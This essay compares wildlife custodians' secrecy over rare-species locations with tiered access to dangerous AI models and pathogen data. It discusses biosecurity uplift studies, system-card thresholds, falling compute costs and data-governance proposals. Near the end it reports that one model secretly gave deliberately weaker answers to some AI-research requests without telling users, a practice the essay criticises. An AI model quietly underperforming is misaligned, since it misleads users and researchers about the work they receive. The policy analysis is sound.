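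Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block whole dual-use subjects, such as virology and toxicology. Ecologists know the problem with such broad restrictions. Chapman regrets that custodians often restrict data on an entire group of plants when collectors want only a few charismatic cacti or orchids.

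### When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

AI researchers have borrowed rules about secrecy before, mostly from computer security. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. OpenAI's critics drew on the same field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, wrote that researchers needed such models to guard against misuse. A student who had helped to copy and publish GPT-2 pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

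Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use this debate to show why rules borrowed from another field can mislead. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Other threats are harder to defend against. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help it protect itself from one.

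To judge whether a publication will help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would otherwise discover the knowledge or hear it from one another, and whether they could understand and use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Even if it is new to them and they can use it, the benefit depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

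This framework fits an orchid reasonably well, though applying it to wildlife is an inference. A casual collector with a phone is in the Goldilocks zone, because they could follow coordinates to a rare orchid but probably couldn't find one unaided. A professional dealer who already knows the wood gains nothing from the coordinates. The defence might be a fence or a warden, which is expensive but only has to cover one wood. Custodians can therefore keep the location secret until the site is protected, as they tried to do for the night parrot.

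According to Shevlane and Dafoe, AI misuse is often harder to defend against because the weakness is in ordinary social life. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can change that habit. Software that detects AI-generated material helps only up to a point. Grover, a model that researchers built to study fake news by generating it, could also detect its own articles. But when the researchers filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder for it to detect.

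Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of AI companies, so they don't conclude that researchers should publish less overall.

Their examples are from 2019, and the balance between the benefits and harms of disclosure probably now differs a great deal between subjects. Anthropic sells a product that uses one of its strongest models to find flaws in customers' software and suggest patches. If defenders get such a model first, disclosure may still do more good than harm in cybersecurity, but there is no comparable patch for a new virus.

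Shevlane and Dafoe want AI researchers to learn from many fields and to be wary of copying any one of them. The same caution applies to ecology. Chapman's presumption in favour of releasing data makes sense when most records are harmless and the worst mistake would lose one population. Applying it to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need a separate justification.

### What would a wrongdoer know already?

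GBIF's question about what wrongdoers already know is a test of marginal uplift, so it applies to AI too. It is less reliable for capabilities, though, because they increase in small steps. Once a dealer knows which wood the orchid is in, a second source for the location adds almost nothing. But suppose ten developers each release a model that makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet together the ten models make success about 2.6 times as likely (1.1^10).

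Shevlane and Dafoe recognised this problem. They reject the excuses that someone else will soon publish the same research, or that a paper adds little to what is already in print. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for a profession deciding on its rules, but a single company can't make its competitors follow it. A developer therefore needs to compare a new model with the models already available, to see what withholding it would achieve, and with no AI at all, to see how dangerous AI models have become.

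### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that makes the second comparison. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

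Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no instructions, and made them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

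Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

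Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

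The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Even so, the trial is much better evidence than ecologists have about poachers and published locations, because it had a comparison group.

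### What do stronger models change?

AI developers now release each major model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

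Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, although it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged about 0.22. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with its help gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring subjects. The chemistry experts disagreed more. Two rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

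Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the higher threshold, mainly because it has few original ideas and poor judgement. The model also gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and made errors of scale of tenfold or more. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans.

This suggests that the people who gain most from current models may be trained scientists working outside their own speciality, rather than complete beginners. Another exercise in the system card also suggests this. Five PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without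 the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much difference it made.

The next version, Mythos 5.2, seems to be another modest improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's system card, quotes the graders of a similar exercise, who estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed the higher threshold, but he doubts that tests like these would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

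Stronger models have therefore made substantial uplift more plausible, especially for people with some training, but these tests don't measure how often people succeed in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work. Repeating their trial with current models, and with both trained biologists and novices, would reveal more than another written test.

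### How much harm could one failure do?

A thief who learns an orchid's location can take every specimen there and, if the species grows nowhere else, drive it extinct. That loss is permanent but limited to one species. A biological weapon made with an AI model's help could harm people far from where its maker used the model, and an infectious one could keep spreading.

The greater the possible harm, the more a small chance of secrecy is worth. In the earlier invented example of Ryan and colleagues' score, partial secrecy gave up 30 units of benefit to avoid 60 units of harm, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was below 50%. If the avoidable harm were 60,000 units, partial secrecy would be worthwhile even with a 99.9% chance of a leak.

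But this assumes that the harm is certain if the information gets out. Many people would dig up a valuable orchid, but very few want to start an epidemic, and most of those would probably fail. If the chance of a successful attack were one in a thousand, the expected harm would fall back to 60 units and the threshold to 50%. The decision therefore depends on multiplying a very large harm by a very small probability, and nobody knows that probability well. Ecologists also lack good figures, but their wrong guesses would do much less harm.

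### Why withholding a capability mainly buys time

Some locations, such as that of the wild Wollemi pines, stay secret for decades. Nobody can discover one just by building a bigger computer, although AI can help narrow a search. An AI capability is different because other developers can reproduce it without learning anything from the first developer, and it quickly becomes cheaper to use.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

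If a dangerous task needed $1 million of computing today and its cost fell at that rate, it would cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. In general, if the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is:

years = ln F / ln r

A thousandfold fall takes about 2.7 years at 13-fold a year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. A thousandfold fall would take 2.2 years at the faster rate and 5.9 at the slower one.

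Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Much of the protection from a high price may therefore disappear in the first year.

These figures are for exam questions and games, and the cost of a long laboratory project may not fall at the same rate. One reader replied to Roodman and Bye that the cost of finishing real work also includes retries, checking and human approval, which probably get cheaper more slowly. A low price also doesn't help an attacker if every company selling the model refuses the request, so the attacker needs a careless seller or a model with open weights.

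However, the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card lag the strongest models by a year or less on several general measures, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Those measures don't test whether a model can help make a weapon, and developers of open models may try to remove knowledge about weapons. But if dangerous skills spread at the same pace as general ones, a company that withholds a model gains roughly a year before people can run something similar at home.

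A year's delay can be valuable if defenders use it to prepare, as conservationists did while the night parrot's site was secret. For AI, defenders might fix software flaws or improve the screening of DNA orders before the capability spreads. If nobody uses the time, withholding the model only postpones the harm.

### Who holds the capability, and can they take it back?

Hong and colleagues needed models from only three companies to give novices the strongest AI of mid-2025. Species records are spread over far more institutions, and one careless herbarium can reveal a location that all the others have hidden. In principle, a few AI companies could agree on restrictions much more easily. But they would need the cooperation of developers that don't yet have the capability and may soon build it. Herbaria don't have this problem, because a herbarium with no record of an orchid can't reveal where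 it grows.

Both kinds of custodian have to give defenders access. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted one. A consultant who gets an orchid's exact location from the RSPB has similar access, but keeps the coordinates after the contract ends. A user whose account Anthropic closes keeps the answers already received but can't ask for more.

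A developer can even withdraw a model from everyone. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the models' system card, reports that access to both stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, because of a US government export-control directive. By August, Anthropic was adjusting Fable 5's safeguards again. If the company had published the weights on launch day, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the models throughout.

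## Should hazardous biological data and tools be tiered in the same way?

Withholding an AI capability is difficult because other developers can train a similar model. For some biological models, however, they also need data that laboratories have to produce by experiment. The custodian of a new dataset on a dangerous virus can withhold it and still publish nearly everything else, as with an orchid's coordinates. Early in 2026, three groups proposed ways to restrict such data and the AI tools that biologists build from it. They borrowed from medical privacy, DNA suppliers and banking, not from wildlife databases, so the comparisons with species data here are inferences.

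### Five levels of data

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) proposed a system of Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*. The levels depend on what an AI model could learn from a dataset. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) gave technical and legal details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

Some of the evidence for this approach comes from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers excluded from the training data any viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans. The model did poorly on tasks about human viruses, but it improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on viruses that infect eukaryotes.

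| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, including whether they can jump between species | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How easily viruses likely to infect humans spread, and how severe they are | Users with approval for a particular use |
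| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than known natural strains | Users who have passed screening beforehand |

BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data. The levels' names resemble those of laboratory safety levels, but a dataset's level does not depend on the kind of laboratory that produced it.

Each level adds to the controls of the one below. At BDL-1, the data provider logs who uses the data, limits how much they can take and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a surge of downloads just before someone leaves their job. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and hidden watermarks that could help officials trace a leaked copy. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. English researchers already analyse health records this way, but they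 don't use this approach to train large AI models.

Australia's workspace for species data is similar, and wildlife custodians could add the same check on results if it lacks one. They might be less keen on another BDL-3 control, planting false data that no legitimate project should need to see who opens it. Chapman objects to falsifying records, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed decoy could end up in legitimate research.

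### Who would set the level?

Under GBIF's guide, custodians judge their own records. Bloomfield and colleagues think that scientists and their funders are not objective enough to do this for dangerous pathogens. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write rules for all scientists, including those in private companies. Many existing US rules on risky research apply only to institutions that take government grants.

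A lead scientist would propose a level before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review it. The Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Decisions on classification and access would have a guaranteed time limit, and scientists could appeal them to an independent body. These safeguards matter because committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have found it difficult or impossible to appeal.

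Wildlife custodians could adopt both protections. South Australia tells applicants to allow about two weeks for species data but doesn't guarantee that timeframe. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a guarantee but don't specify a number of days, so it is only a principle so far.

They also want rules that leave little room for personal judgement. They criticise existing American policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They recognise that the definitions need more work and want the Board to specify which virus families, types of data and quantities belong at each level. Until it does, two committees could easily put the same dataset at different levels.

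GBIF's guide offers a better way to end secrecy because it recommends a review date for each restricted record. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to revisit its rules regularly, but they don't propose a review date for each dataset. A dataset classified before the experiment could therefore keep its original level even after the results turn out to be harmless or someone else publishes the same information.

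The species systems also have a better compromise, because users who don't qualify for exact locations can usually still see coarser ones. The data levels mostly control who gets access, not how much detail each person sees, although a trusted research environment could release summaries.

### Why existing data would stay open

The levels would apply only to newly created data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who advises the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, says that trying to remove information already on the internet would probably fail and could harm research and public health systems that rely on it. The advice in Chapman's guide is similar for species records readily available elsewhere. Yassif adds that most of the data needed to train future biological models doesn't exist yet.

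Leaving old data open limits what the levels can achieve. Some developers of open biological models try to make them safer by leaving dangerous data out of training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) reports a test of this method on protein models. It describes the method as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data. Anyone who can download the missing data may be able to restore the dangerous ability by fine-tuning the model on it.

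Bloomfield and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same weakness. If the most dangerous new data stays under control, developers can worry less about releasing their models openly, because fewer people will have dangerous data to add to the models. This argument works only if Yassif is right that the important data is still to come.

### Four levels of tool

Biologists also use AI tools trained on such data, for example to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers for these tools, developed through interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. One interviewee described such a tool as a condensed form of its training data, which is a good reason to govern the two together. If a developer withholds a model but publishes its code and data,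 a skilled person with enough computing power can train an equivalent one.

The framework combines the tool's risk with the kind of access a user has, such as downloading the full model or using it through an interface the developer controls.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
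| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

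People who are allowed to download tools at one level can use tools at the next level up through an interface. The developer can relax the rules in this way because it can watch for odd patterns of use and refuse requests. An interface can also help people who are allowed to download a model but lack the computers or skill to run it.

The checks on users become stricter with each level. To check that a user is legitimate, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. To check that the user has a reason for access, it might make a video call or ask for government identification, then look for publications or other signs that the person is a scientist. For a specific project, it also examines the plans, perhaps by asking for grant documents or calling a colleague.

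What Carter and Butchello ask for is more explicit than most published procedures for species data. Phoning an applicant's colleague would take little effort and would expose a thief who had invented a project. DNA suppliers go further and often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer when a customer orders DNA that resembles a pathogen's. Carter and Butchello ask for less partly because an AI tool supplies only a design, not the material to make it.

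Their framework leaves developers to assess their own tools, much as GBIF leaves custodians to assess their own species records. It recommends updating the guidance over time but sets no date for reviewing an individual tool, even though a tool's risk can rise or fall. An experiment might validate a level 2 model and make it more dangerous, or a better open model might make restrictions on it pointless. Chapman's advice to reconsider a restriction whenever someone requests access would be easy to adopt here.

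### Should universities vouch for their scientists?

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that hosts of biological AI tools adopt safeguards similar to those of banks, which have to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The paper calls its three safeguards tiers, but every user passes through all of them, so they are not access tiers like those for species data.

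First, a scientist applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms who they are and what they want to do. The host decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter requirements for riskier tools. Second, software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and dangerous functions. Third, the host watches each user's behaviour over time.

A user whose output is flagged doesn't necessarily lose access. If a scientist developing an influenza vaccine generates something that resembles a viral protein, a reviewer can see that it fits the project. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy) does the same, the reviewer investigates further. Feldman and colleagues prefer to judge the user because software can't reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous.

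GBIF lets its data suppliers decide which users are genuine. Feldman and colleagues give much of that decision to the user's employer, who probably knows the user better than a data supplier does. This might suit the zoologists who didn't want to control access to their own data. But an employer may also want its scientist's project to succeed, and Bloomfield and colleagues asked for a neutral Board because of this kind of conflict of interest.

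Hosts would share a list of people and institutions they had banned, so that those banned from one tool couldn't move to another. This would make bans much more effective, but a mistaken ban would do much more damage. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and time limits to each host. A scientist who loses access to every major tool needs a guaranteed appeal more than one who loses access to a single dataset. Bans might also need an expiry or review date.

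Feldman and colleagues argue that researchers will tolerate the checks, since banks process huge numbers of payments despite similar rules. That argument is reasonable about inconvenience, but it doesn't show how many criminals the banks stop. Feldman and colleagues accept that a state could set up a front institution, that a real scientist could misuse a tool slowly and carefully, and that none of this works for a model that anyone can download.

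### Would these rules have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Restrictions that are a minor burden in normal times could be dangerous in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, considers how the data levels would have worked at the start of 2020. Its author admires the proposal but thinks an emergency could be its hardest test.

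Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, before most governments had begun to respond. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used this research to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The essay suggests that much of the data would have been classified as BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

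The genome would apparently have been at BDL-1, which covers genetic sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotes. A single genome might have been exempt, because Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board's rules to depend partly on the quantity of data. Even if it wasn't exempt, registering users need not have taken long. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, already requires users to give an institutional email address and agree to its terms. The later studies would have been more likely to face delays, because each new use would have needed approval.

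Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem. They want policymakers to remove restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak", and their article in *Science* suggests that expert panels could provide for such exceptions. But the essay points out that in January 2020, a decision would have been needed before the scale of the threat was clear, and perhaps before a panel had convened.

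Approved users can still get restricted data, so a vaccine company with accredited staff and a trusted research environment could have started work at once. But many of the people who turned to COVID-19 research in early 2020 had been working on something else, and they would have been waiting for approval at the worst time. Ecologists had a similar but milder problem after Australia's bushfires.

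It might be better to reverse the default, so that data on any virus newly found to be spreading between people stays open unless the Board votes to restrict it. A slow committee would then delay the restriction instead of the vaccine. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) calls for clear triggers for action on AI and biosecurity before a crisis. When governments set those triggers, they could also agree on one for lifting restrictions, much as the night parrot's guardians set conditions for releasing its call.

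An automatic exemption also has a drawback, because nobody can take back the data after the outbreak ends. The essay's author observes that open data matters most when the security case for restricting it is strongest. The exemption might therefore need to exclude experiments on making the virus more dangerous, if vaccine developers can manage without them.

### Who would be left out?

Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that the usual measures of an applicant's legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automatic check, to assess each applicant's information. Some scientists may also be afraid to identify themselves if their research could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

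The people who most need the information may not have the usual credentials. The Indigenous rangers who protect the western night parrots could listen for the bird because its call was public, so they did not have to qualify as scientists to get access to it. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, but the outsider would have to find one willing to take responsibility.

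The secure systems are also expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared research environment that small laboratories can use, with user fees covering some of the running costs. This would help small American laboratories, but fees could still exclude poorer foreign ones. Some foreign scientists might also be reluctant to use a platform run by the US government.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is trying to address this as it builds an AI platform for responding to new diseases. In March 2026, it discussed the platform at a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa. Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that participants said judgements about trusted users should depend on local context and that the people overseeing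 them should be representative. CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance. These two aims can conflict because a rule that everyone applies identically can't take much account of local circumstances.

### Which data matters?

A wildlife custodian knows that exact coordinates can lead a thief to an orchid, but nobody is as sure which data makes a biological model dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data on what viruses do, and not just their genetic sequences, to learn the most worrying skills. But they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses thrive. If models become good enough at inferring what viruses do from their sequences, the higher levels will restrict the wrong data, and the system will need revision.

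Their assumption has some support so far. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still perform poorly on cases that differ from their training data, particularly the effects of viral mutations, and that specialised tools do better on specific tasks. This could change quickly. Yassif considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover much more.

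Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and suggest testing them by training models with and without particular datasets and comparing what the models can do. Like the ecologists' experiments with blurred locations, such a test should also measure how much honest users lose. Removing a dataset might barely affect a model's dangerous skills while making it much worse at designing vaccines.

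### What had anyone adopted by late 2026?

A few organisations already used tiers for biological data or tools. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an interface, but lets only academic and other non-commercial users download the weights. Such choices are often partly commercial, but Microsoft restricted access for security reasons. It worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, to set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences could get past DNA suppliers' screening. This case is the closest to a journal withholding a rare turtle's coordinates.

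CEPI has made tiered access a central part of its planned platform, but Carter and Olsen say the technical development is only just beginning. NTI was still calling its framework "proposed" in a September 2026 article, and had said it would explore building a demonstration platform. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, has applied a similar idea to chatbots. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 prompts on topics the group thinks should be restricted, available to verified researchers, or open to everyone.

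Most developers of biological tools had done much less. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 1.4% of the biological models that were not large language models, compared with 95% of the leading language models. Developers had shared the training data for about 46% of all the models in the dataset. Many of the unprotected tools may be harmless, since Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach their two highest levels. But the figures suggest that few developers had begun to sort the dangerous tools from the rest.

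No government appears to have adopted the data levels. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write a first version of the rules if Congress is slow. Most of the higher-level data comes from the United States, so American rules could have a large effect even before other countries agreed to follow them, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Podrocket's notes on an interview with two of the proposal's authors.

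In June 2026, Senator Todd Young proposed a bill to create a single entry point where researchers could find high-quality biological data, especially data the government manages or funds. Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill would preserve privacy protections and keep the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting the data. A shared entry point could make tiers easier to run, as Australia's service does for species data, but it could also make dangerous data easier to find if nobody sorts it first. In September, members of both houses introduced a bill to strengthen cybersecurity for biotechnology and sensitive genomic data, as Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*.

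The European Union instead regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that these assessments have focused on the version ordinary customers use and have covered programmes for trusted users less consistently. Trusted users may face fewer safeguards, so admitting the wrong person could be more dangerous.

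## What does this imply for releasing dangerous AI models?

Developers of language models have gone further than most developers of biological tools in deciding who may use what. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their strongest hacking tools for approved users. Anthropic also changed its rules several times in six months, so some of the lessons from species records can be tested against events. None of the AI sources below discusses wildlife, so the lessons are inferences.

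### From GPT-2 to structured access

When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, some AI researchers supported the decision but many prominent ones were very critical, according to *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019). One of the critics, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. OpenAI published larger versions in steps and released the full model that November.

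Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that much of the disagreement over release came from different beliefs about the risks, whether somebody else would release a similar model anyway, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. A person who expects such systems soon has a reason to practise withholding on a fairly harmless one. They also split the decision into what to release, when, and to whom, which are the same choices a custodian faces with a record of an orchid's location.

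*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises two influential proposals for releasing AI models. Irene Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient, from keeping a model closed, through staged release and use over the internet, to publishing everything. Each step towards openness gives up some control. Toby Shevlane introduced the idea of structured access.

### Nine weeks from restriction to release

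On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

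Access then widened quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organisations to the project in early June, some of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, to the Glasswing partners. It split access the same way for the next version in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

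OpenAI similarly limited a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders in April, according to the security website AppSec Santa (2026). Google was one of the Glasswing partners.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview, the model that started this debate, and distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting them. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

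The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. As with the geckos, there is no comparison group. A fair test would give an older model the same budget and code.

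### Restrict a route to harm

Chapman tells custodians to identify how a record could lead to harm before hiding it. For hacking, Epoch AI's distinction suggests that restrictions are most effective when they cover building exploits. Anthropic's current rules are partly consistent with this. Anyone can use its ordinary models to review code and fix known problems, but developing exploits requires special approval.

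Defenders as well as attackers use working exploits, because an exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this proof is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. A developer that has identified the route to harm may therefore still have to judge whether a user is an attacker or a defender.

In biology, Anthropic began with something much closer to a blanket rule. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said it was worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and that its models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. But it admitted that the block was too broad, and that it had accepted this to release the model sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the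 most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were.

A broad block is easier to defend at launch than later, because at launch the developer does not yet know which questions are dangerous. Anthropic narrowed its block in August. iNaturalist's blanket rule in Australia lasted much longer, until a user reviewed it.

### Tell users when an answer is weaker

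Fable 5 had another safeguard. When users asked for certain kinds of help with building advanced AI models, it deliberately gave less effective answers without telling them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company described the practice in the model's system card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement left it out.

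This is the AI equivalent of publishing a false location without a label. It affected only a tiny share of traffic, but that traffic came from AI researchers, who might have been testing the model or using it in an experiment and could not have known which results to throw away. Ecologists have trouble even with labelled data, since only four of 170 articles using iNaturalist records acknowledged the blurring.

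Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch. It told Fortune (2026) that such requests would now visibly go to the weaker model, and that software using Fable 5 would receive a reason. Researchers can therefore record the reason and exclude the affected answers, much as a modeller excludes blurred records. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

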